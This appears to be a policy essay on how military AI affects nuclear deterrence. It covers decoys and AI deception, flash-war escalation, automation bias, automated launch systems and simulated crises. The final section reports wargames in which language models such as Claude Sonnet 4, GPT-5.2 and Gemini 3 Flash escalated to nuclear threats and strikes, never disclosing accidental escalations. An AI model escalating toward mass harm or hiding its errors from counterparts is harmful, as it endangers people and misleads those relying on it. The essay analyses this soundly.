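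Even a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies that spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research, development and administration, and 31 to 51 per cent on production. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach a factor of ten, it would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some production savings. For example, a satellite navigation instrument can sell for more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But fuel, factories, metal and flight tests would still cost money.

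The victim would also have time to react, because nobody could hide tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. It could build more launchers, spread them out or keep more submarines at sea. Pimpale replies that each new silo would cost the victim more than it would cost the attacker to defeat it. That may be true of silos, but a decoy that forces the attacker to use a real weapon can be very cheap. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether the winner of a race to build human-level AI could completely dominate the losers.

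Pimpale is more persuasive about what might happen before any of these projects is complete. A state that expects to lose its deterrent in five years has a reason to enlarge its arsenal and rely more on launch on warning now. Those steps could make war more likely even if the attacker's satellites and drones never worked.

### Deception and the fog of war

Both arguments for a successful disarming strike depend on finding hidden weapons, but the side that is hiding them can use AI too. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that AI may help the hiding side more. In one of their examples, engineers could train two programs against each other, one producing fakes and the other trying to detect them, and use them to imitate the signals that a missile launcher gives off. Engineers could also feed an expensive sensor plenty of data that neither a human analyst nor a machine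 can interpret.

Geist and Blumenthal call a system that plans deception automatically a "fog of war machine". The hiding side has an advantage in building one because it can study its own forces as closely as it likes, while the searching side must learn from incomplete data that the enemy may have corrupted. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that the generative AI now used for deception can create false radar, acoustic and thermal signatures.

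Deception can defeat a disarming strike even if it rarely works. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker's software classifies 95 per cent of each correctly. The software would mark 95 launchers and 45 decoys as targets, so the attacker would have to hit only 140 objects instead of 1,000, but five launchers would survive. If the attacker set the software to accept weaker evidence in order to catch those five, it would have to hit many more decoys.

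Geist developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Lin's 2025 review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, distinguishes two reasons why more sensors may not help. First, the data may be false, and deciding what to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply. Second, more data can rule out mistaken pictures of the battlefield, but the computation needed to combine it all can grow faster than the available computing power. For example, there are about 3.6 million ways to match ten launchers in one satellite image with ten in the next, and about 2.4 billion billion ways to match 20 with 20.

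Lin accepts that the argument is limited because good software does not try every match. The theory concerns a worst case that a commander may never face, and an approximate answer may also be good enough if the designers' assumptions are sound. This is a fair objection for most kinds of warfare, but a disarming strike leaves little room for approximation, and an enemy with decoys will try to create the worst case. Lin also finds it absurd to assume that a state would let its forces become vulnerable without taking countermeasures. Lieber, who usually takes the other side of this debate, told Inside Science that North Korea would have countermeasures to whatever technology the United States developed.

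Geist's view has had some influence on military advice. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report that Geist co-wrote, treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions and advises the US armed forces to look for ways to use AI in deception.

But deception does not reliably produce stability. An attacker that suspects decoys has to assume that some weapons will survive, which keeps its F high. An attacker that is completely fooled may think it has located every launcher when it has located only decoys. It would then believe its F was low when it was actually close to S. To deter a rival, a state should therefore want the rival to know that it uses decoys but not which objects are decoys. Geist and Blumenthal expect a more "jittery" world, in which neither side can judge the military balance and even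 an honest attempt at openness may look like a trick.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 is a rare real example of an attack on part of a nuclear power's retaliatory force. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small drones from containers on lorries near the bases. According to Fakti.bg, the SBU said it used 117 drones and hit at least five airfields. Two of the bases were 1,800 and 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*.

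The SBU claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* found that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed and drone footage showed up to 23 affected. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) puts the number of strategic bombers destroyed at about 11. In another report, The Insider estimated that the attack put 12 to 14 bombers, or up to 15 per cent of the known fleet, out of service at least temporarily. At least 85 per cent of the bombers therefore escaped, and the attack did not touch Russia's submarines or land-based missiles.

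AI's role is poorly documented, and the main source is the SBU itself. The SBU said, in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*, that the drones combined AI algorithms with manual control, and that some lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. Litnarovych, in *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases*, cites an unconfirmed report that developers trained the targeting software on Soviet-era bombers in a Ukrainian museum. If these accounts are right, AI helped the drones reach and hit their targets. Finding the targets was easy because the bombers stood in the open at known bases.

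Russia called the attacks terrorism. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers* reports that Russia also confirmed some damage and arrests. The Russian defence ministry claimed to have repelled the strikes in three of the five regions. Within a week Russia launched heavy missile and drone attacks on Ukraine and described them as a response. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but this only weakly supports the claim that a state with plenty of surviving forces can absorb a loss without panic, because Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, could not have followed the attack with a nuclear strike.

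The attack did show that cheap drones can destroy bombers on the ground far from any front line. Nine days later, Maxim Starchak wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that the attack had exposed how vulnerable Russia's aircraft were. He also warned of uncertainty about how Russia would develop its nuclear forces while arms control was not functioning.

### How confidence affects the use of AI

Horowitz's central claim is that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A state with safe submarines gains little from faster automated warning, which would add a risk of error to a system that already works. But a state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of a war may accept that risk and even automate retaliation.

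Horowitz sees some signs of this pattern. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into the core of the nuclear system. Russia, which considers its conventional forces weaker than America's, has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, a long-range underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be even more tempted. But Russia also has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so the number of weapons doesn't by itself determine how secure a government feels. Like Johnson, Horowitz also expects some autocrats to be drawn to automation because they distrust their own officers.

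If Horowitz is right, better tracking could be dangerous even where it falls well short of enabling a disarming strike. A weaker state could lose enough confidence in its second-strike capability to automate its nuclear forces, which would give the stronger state more reason to fear an accidental launch.

Trust in the technology also matters, and Horowitz expects it to go through three stages. In the first, people think a new system is better than it is, and automation bias is most dangerous. He cites the American Patriot air defence system, which misidentified friendly aircraft in 2003 and led its operators to shoot them down. In the second, disappointment or accidents create a trust gap, and people rely on the system less than they should. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. In the third, which he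 calls calibration, experience brings people's expectations into line with the system's performance.

Each stage affects the decision to strike first in a different way. An overconfident government might believe that its software has found every enemy launcher, and so underestimate F. During a trust gap, officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm, and so overestimate p. Horowitz allows that a little excess distrust could be useful in missile warning because it protects against automation bias.

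Calibration may be hard to achieve in nuclear affairs because it depends on feedback. A navy can test its tracking software against its own submarines, and sometimes against a rival's in peacetime, but it can't practise finding a rival's entire force in a crisis, when the rival has dispersed its launchers and is using every deception it has kept in reserve. Leaders could use the software for years and still have no good estimate of q.

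Horowitz presents all of this as theory and calls his three-stage model notional. He says nuclear forces have adopted AI too recently for anyone to make even a weak empirical claim about its effect on stability. The few examples he gives are consistent with the thesis, but governments keep most of the relevant decisions secret, and a state can have several reasons for building the same machine.

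## How control over escalation is lost

A state that doubts its second-strike capability may hand part of its nuclear response to machines, which leaves its leaders with less control in a crisis. A government controls escalation if it can choose its next step, stop, and get its rival to recognise that it has stopped. Losing any one of these abilities can keep a conflict going. For example, a government may order a ceasefire that all its forces obey, but its rival may keep attacking because it thinks the pause is a trick.

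### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 included each kind of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a state means to raise the level of a conflict and expects its rival to see the step that way. President Kennedy escalated deliberately when he ordered a naval blockade of Cuba after American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites there. Sethi (2026) points out in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that Kennedy chose a blockade because it gave both sides time to find a political solution.

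Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect its rival to see the act as escalatory. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the submarine's officers apparently did not know of it, and some seem to have thought they were under attack. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered his men to prepare it before others calmed him down.

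Accidental escalation results from an act that no responsible authority intended. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia because its pilot had lost his bearings on a flight to the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

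A threat of retaliation can deter deliberate escalation, but it can't deter a destroyer captain who does not think he is escalating or a pilot who is lost. The threat may even increase the danger, because a submarine crew that expects war is more likely to mistake a signal for an attack.

### When machines respond to machines

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked at the Pentagon, has warned of a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems react to each other so fast that people struggle to control the escalation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared this to stock trading, where people cannot intervene within milliseconds.

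On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania puts the losses at about $1 trillion and says unexpected behaviour by trading algorithms made the crash worse. Regulators found that one large sell order set off the fall, and that fast trading programs then sold the same contracts back and forth among themselves. The slide in the main futures contract ended after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds.

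A simple invented model shows when such a spiral grows. Suppose each side answers with k times the force it perceives, and people intervene after n exchanges, counting each response by either side as one exchange. An incident that starts with an intensity of 1 then reaches an intensity of k^n:

| k | Intensity after 2 exchanges | Intensity after 20 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

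The speed of responses determines n, the number of exchanges that take place before people can intervene. If people need ten minutes to notice an incident and intervene, there is time for two exchanges when officers take five minutes over each response, and for 20 when software takes 30 seconds. The doctrine that engineers build into the software determines k, the size of each response relative to the one before. If k is 1.2, faster responses turn a small clash into a battle before anyone can stop it, but if k is 0.9, they make the clash die out sooner.

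A rule of restrained response may not prevent escalation if sensors overestimate attacks. If each side means to answer with 0.9 times the force used against it, but overestimates that force by a third, k is actually 1.2. One side can stop the spiral alone. If one side answers with 1.2 times the force it perceives and the other with 0.8, every two exchanges multiply the intensity by 0.96, and 20 exchanges reduce it to about two-thirds. The restrained side has to accept suffering more damage than it inflicts. It could also forbid its software to exceed a fixed level of force without human approval. If both sides set that limit at three times the original intensity, a spiral with a k of 1.2 would stop growing after six exchanges.

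War differs from the stock market in several ways, some of which make it look more dangerous. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre noted that regulators have installed circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock if its price moves too quickly, and that battlefields have none. No authority can halt both sides in a war the way an exchange can halt all trading. A missile strike also can't be reversed, whereas the exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades of 2010 afterwards.

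Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A computer can make thousands of trades a second at almost no cost, while missiles take minutes to arrive and armed forces run out of them. Trading firms write programs to trade, but soldiers in peacetime normally have orders to hold their fire, so k is zero for most incidents. No known war has begun as a flash war, but one is most plausible in cyber operations and radio jamming, where responses are almost instant and use few resources, or between drones and air defences that are already fighting.

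Scharre expects competition to weaken these safeguards. As his interviewer, Rodriguez, summarises the argument, armed forces may not want to remove people from decisions but may feel forced to if a rival's machines are faster. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines decided faster but badly. The pressure is real in missile defence, where a person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile, but weaker for the decision to open fire. A navy can require an officer to approve the first shot and let software handle the defence once missiles are in the air.

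A flash war may not require fully autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China in which neither side had deployed such weapons. Their scenario is fictional, but it raises the practical problem that officers who approve every recommendation without examining it do little to slow the exchange.

### When people follow the machine

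Psychologists studied automation bias long before armed forces began using modern AI. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do, according to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave false instructions about another six.

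Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, even though their instruments contradicted it. But they did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An air force that looked only at average performance would therefore keep the aid, and might not notice the new kind of error until it had serious consequences.

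On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it gave correct instructions 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. They often followed it anyway. In an interview with Aviation Today (2000), Skitka suggested that people like to take short cuts, and checking the gauges takes effort.

A second experiment tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a co-pilot made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed fewer false instructions, 2.59 out of six instead of 3.84, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so they couldn't watch the gauges constantly. Even so, the result matters for nuclear forces, which commonly require two people to act together. That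 rule prevents one person from launching alone, but it protects less when both believe the same faulty screen.

Trained pilots made similar errors in a simulator. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they later said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), the pilots also told the experimenters they had seen other signs of fire, when there were none.

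Automation bias can make a human check nearly useless. In the earlier example of nuclear warning, one alarm from a very accurate sensor meant a 9 per cent chance of attack. Suppose an officer reviews each alarm and confirms 95 per cent of real ones. If he confirms only 3 per cent of false ones, his confirmation raises the chance of attack to 76 per cent. If he confirms 65 per cent of false ones, the rate at which Skitka's students followed false instructions, it raises the chance to only 13 per cent. A leader with a strike threshold of 60 per cent who mistook the second kind of officer for the first would start a war over an alarm that was probably false.

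Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In each of ten rounds, respondents had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

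People with some background in AI were the most likely to follow an AI's advice. The predicted chance of changing an answer after an AI recommendation was 20 per cent for those with the least background, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. In the harder rounds, where they had less time or the aircraft was harder to see, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice. They changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the source was still in testing, they followed the algorithm more often.

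Changing an answer is not always a sign of bias, since people should correct a mistake when the advice is right. The respondents also had nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are a reasonable sample because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft. But those personnel practise with a particular system, which could make them either better at spotting its errors or more used to following its advice.

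During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because the units routinely relied on automatic settings. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, and Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so the crew had good reason to doubt the classification but very little time to do so. The deaths did not escalate the war because the victims were on the same side as the Patriot crews. The same mistake about a Russian aircraft could have caused accidental escalation between nuclear powers.

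### When an order to stop doesn't arrive

A government also loses control when its forces act without its orders or can't receive them. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot. They couldn't reach their commander and didn't have Moscow's permission. American plans called for an air strike on the missile site responsible, but Kennedy didn't order one.

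AI can make an attack harder to call off. Some drones now use it to continue to their targets after jamming cuts their link to the operator, as Ukraine says some of its drones did when they attacked Russian bomber bases. An order to stop can't reach a drone that has lost this link. Engineers could program the drones to abort whenever they lost contact, but then the enemy could defeat them by jamming, which the software is meant to prevent.

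In a large force, some units are likely to miss a ceasefire order even when communications are very reliable. If each of 200 units has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing the order, the chance that at least one keeps fighting is 87 per cent. A single late attack is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, but a rival that expects perfect discipline may take it as proof and resume the war.

The rival also has to believe the message announcing the ceasefire. Sethi warns that a fake video of a leader making a nuclear threat could escalate a crisis. Convincing fakes could also lead a government to dismiss a genuine ceasefire offer, especially if an enemy had already deceived it.

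A great power has even less control over allies and other forces that it supports but does not command. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that the superpowers kept proxy conflicts from drawing them into war with each other partly because they could communicate, had hours to decide, and could keep some distance from the forces they backed. In the Korean War, for example, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots, and both governments found it useful to keep quiet about it. Kempkey and colleagues think autonomous weapons and faster decisions could make this distance harder to keep.

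In one of Kempkey and colleagues' models, the chance that a smaller conflict leads to war between great powers depends on the chances that they take opposite sides, that the confrontation escalates, and that they fail to calm it down. A small loss of control can greatly increase the chance that they fail. To use invented figures, if great powers now calm down 95 per cent of such confrontations, a drop to 90 per cent would double the number that end in war. Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the size of AI's effect, and they say that AI might also help with crisis management.

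Sethi's paper can be used to check whether these are the only ways to lose control. It lists four ways military AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence: it could make second-strike forces seem vulnerable, weaken confidence in NC3, compress decision time, or make a rival seem more able to win than it is. Damage to NC3 can cut leaders off from their forces. Compressed decision time allows more exchanges before people intervene and gives an officer less chance to question what a screen shows. Fears about second-strike forces can lead a state to put its weapons on high alert, which makes a mistake more dangerous.

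Leaders who overrate their own AI can start a war even if they have full control of their forces. Better communications and human approval of every launch would not stop them, because the attack would be deliberate. Sethi offers the reassurance that no attacker can be certain of disarming its enemy, but this restrains only leaders who doubt they would succeed.

### Giving up control on purpose

Governments sometimes want less control over escalation. In what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", a state takes a step, such as sending troops into a disputed city, that creates a risk of a war neither side would choose. The state only has to persuade its rival that it will accept some risk of disaster, not that it would choose disaster.

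Suppose a war would do each side 100 units of harm, and giving way would do 5 units of harm to one side and 10 to the other. To avoid giving way, the first side should accept a risk of war of up to 5 per cent, and the second up to 10 per cent. The side with more at stake can therefore win by raising the risk to, say, 7 per cent. But if each side underestimates how much the other has at stake, both may hold out while the risk keeps growing.

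In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) compare nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Most ways of raising nuclear risk are weaker commitments because a person still has to decide to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system could make a threat more credible, since a computer would carry out even a suicidal threat unless programmed not to.

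### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system came closest to such a machine, but accounts of how it worked differ. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated Perimeter, it used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership, and if not, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

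*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites David Hoffman's history of the Soviet nuclear programme for the claim that, after the leadership gave the order, Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" and would launch the remaining Soviet arsenal. The important difference between the two accounts is whether an officer could still refuse. They may describe different stages, because Perimeter included rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to surviving missiles. That stage could have been automatic even if an officer first had to start it. Perimeter's present condition is also uncertain. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described it as improved and working, while Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

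The public learned of Perimeter only after the Cold War, and a secret machine can't make a threat more credible. The system makes more sense as insurance that the Soviet Union would retaliate even if its leaders were killed. Lowther and McGiffin say, however, that the United States did become aware of the system and used US nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly.

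Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own, because they expected hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles to leave the president with six minutes at most to respond. The president would approve responses in advance, and AI would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and order it. Lowther and McGiffin also considered three other solutions: building forces better able to survive a first strike, attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike, and placing missiles near rivals so that their leaders would have equally little time.

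Lowther and McGiffin's proposal goes further than Perimeter, as they acknowledge, because the software would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming attack, without waiting for a nuclear explosion or a loss of contact with the leadership. They also concede that AI has often failed and that a system can't learn about nuclear war through repeated practice, the way a program can learn the board game Go. Five years later, they renewed the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russia's nuclear threats and North Korea's growing arsenal.

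Critics have attacked the proposal on technical grounds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Horowitz cites automation bias as a reason against it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that no data exist to train a system to fight a nuclear war, and that an enemy might manipulate the information the system receives. A simpler objection is that submarines at sea do not have to fire within a few minutes. If the worry is that nobody will survive to give them the order, the United States could better protect its communications and the president's successors without letting software choose the response.

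An automated system also has to prevent more wars than it causes. Suppose that each year the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack on the United States is 1 in 2,000, and the chance that the system launches by mistake is 1 in 1,000. Even if the system deterred every deliberate attack, it would double the annual risk of nuclear war. Nobody knows either number, and engineers would find it especially hard to estimate how often a system would fail in conditions that have never occurred.

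Leaders in a crisis may want automation anyway. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes war games run by Jacquelyn Schneider, in which players who feared a complete breakdown of command often wanted to automate nuclear launches.

### Whether automated threats work

Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument in three survey experiments in Britain, using a scenario set in 2030 after a Russian invasion of Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, a person kept control of the launch, while in the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed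 that Putin had given the order.

Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO defied the threat, and said whether Britain should join NATO in defying it. The effects of automation were:

| Sample | Believed chance of Russian nuclear use | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower, with 20% strongly opposed instead of 10.9% |
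| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant change |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No statistically significant change | About 9 points lower |

The first sample was the only one in which automation made the threat more credible and also made respondents more willing to back down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an August article for a wider audience, reports both effects. That is a fair summary of the three experiments together, but it obscures the result for the members of Parliament (MPs), who became more willing to back down without finding the threat more credible.

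*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the MPs on average saw a 38.5 per cent chance of nuclear use after the explicit threat under human control and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. After a vaguer nuclear threat, they put it at 34.3 per cent, so making the threat explicit affected credibility more than automating it did. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in control, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public if the threat was unprecedented.

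Several features of the experiments limit what they can show about a real crisis. The MPs saw both versions of the threat, which let each serve as their own comparison but may also have drawn their attention to the difference. Respondents were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to guess. If it saw only a 30 per cent chance that the system was on, an effect of 12 points might shrink to about four.

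The public also expected more accidents. In the first sample, automation added more than 13 points to the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO complied. The MPs showed no such effect. This fear could help the state making the threat, because its rival might give way to end the danger quickly. But it also means some people expected to suffer even if NATO did what Russia wanted.

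### What a more credible threat costs

Automation can strengthen a threat while weakening reassurance. By the earlier formula for punishing a crossed line, a threat deters if r × (d − e) × L > G. Suppose L, the loss from punishment, is 100. If the person in control detects every crossing and makes no false accusations, but would carry out the threat only 40 per cent of the time, the left-hand side is 40. If an automatic system always responds, detects 95 per cent of crossings and wrongly detects one 5 per cent of the time when none has occurred, the left-hand side is 90.

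If the rival would gain 60 by crossing the line, only the automatic threat would deter it. If the rival would gain only 30, the human threat is enough, and automating it would add no deterrence. It would just give a rival that complies an expected loss of 5, where it previously had none. The state making the threat would also suffer if its rival retaliated after a mistaken launch. Automation is therefore useful only when the rival would gain enough from crossing the line to defy a human threat.

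The chance of a false detection, e, depends on what triggers the launch. Perimeter would rarely detect both a nuclear explosion and a silent leadership by mistake. The system in the Estonia scenario would respond to the deployment of strike aircraft, which an air force might send up for an exercise. A system meant to keep NATO out of a conventional war has to react to conventional actions, so it is much more prone to false alarms than one meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

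A human override would reduce the danger but also weaken the threat, because the rival could expect the leader to use it at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments hint at this. In the first, respondents read that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second, partly because a real system might include an override, and the effect on support for defying the threat was no longer statistically significant. The weaker result may also be due to chance. A leader who gives up the override to make the threat more convincing can't cancel the launch if the alarm is false, or if the rival starts to withdraw too late for the sensors to register it.

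A rival facing an automatic launch system may try to disable it instead of backing down. The rival could attack the sensors or the computers that control the launch, but the system might treat such an attack as the start of a war. The rival could also build an automatic system of its own. If each of the two systems had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 30 years would be about 6 per cent. After a mistaken launch, the other system would detect a real attack and respond before anyone could explain the mistake.

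## What simulated crises show

Researchers use wargames because no government has yet faced a rival's automatic launch system in a crisis, and no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war. In a wargame, players make decisions in an invented crisis, and rules or umpires determine the consequences. The players can be officials, students or, more recently, language models.

A wargame can show how certain players reason under certain rules, but not how often wars start, because its designers choose a crisis that is already dangerous and leave out the disputes that diplomats settle before they escalate. A single game can still influence policy. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that a government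 could control nuclear escalation.

Language models can play a game hundreds of times in a few hours, while human players might need months to play it a few dozen times. But League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that repeating a game measures a model's tendencies more precisely but doesn't remove its biases. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

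### The first experiments with language models

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first studies of language models in simulated crises in 2024. According to a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, they tested five models, using a single model to run all eight "nation agents" in each simulation. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

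*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts recommended rules of engagement, then a response after the crisis developed further. The models received descriptions of the players and simulated the same game. Their choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. The players had no nuclear options, so the results concern escalation below nuclear use.

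### Payne's tournament

The best-known study since then is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One side had more warheads and the other a larger army. The models played 21 games, and each model played a copy of itself once. Their developers have since released newer models.

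Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and an action that did not have to match it. They picked from 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a limited nuclear strike 450, and a threat to destroy cities 850. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

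Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the players knew, though half of these games ended in an outright win well before the deadline. The win columns below leave out games between two copies of the same model, while the percentages count each copy as a separate appearance:

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher | Reached 850 or higher | Reached 1,000 |
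|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 changed most, escalating to 450 in only one of six appearances without a deadline but in all eight with one. The samples are small, and a player with an even chance of winning each game would lose four in a row about 6 per cent of the time, but the change in how far GPT-5.2 escalated is harder to explain by chance.

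Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because a rule simulating accidents escalated the lower options it had chosen. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises this rule. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the player intended, and accidents never made an action milder. At 10 per cent, a player taking ten such actions would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. The essay is right that the rule exaggerates escalation and that each model's results combine its choices with accidents.

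There were 46 accidental escalations in 18 games. The models could have told their rivals that an escalation was unintended, but none did. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that he regretted the flight of the U-2 that had strayed over Siberia.

### What the 95 per cent figure means

Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* is typical of press coverage of Payne's study. Many accounts cited a figure of 95 per cent, which the paper uses in two ways. It says that both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and also that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use". King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* repeats the second claim but also calls tactical use "less common" than threats.

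The second figure counts every action that scored 450 or more. Two higher-scoring options, at 850 and 950, are threats in which no weapon explodes. A player who went straight from conventional fighting to threatening cities would therefore count as having used nuclear weapons. The count also includes accidents. So at most 95 per cent of games included a nuclear strike, and the share in which a model deliberately chose one may be lower.

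At least one side made a nuclear signal in all 21 games, and both did in 20. At least one side reached 450 or higher in 20 games, and 850 or higher in 16. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Even if a count of 20 out of 21 were exactly right, a true rate anywhere from about 76 to nearly 100 per cent could have produced it.

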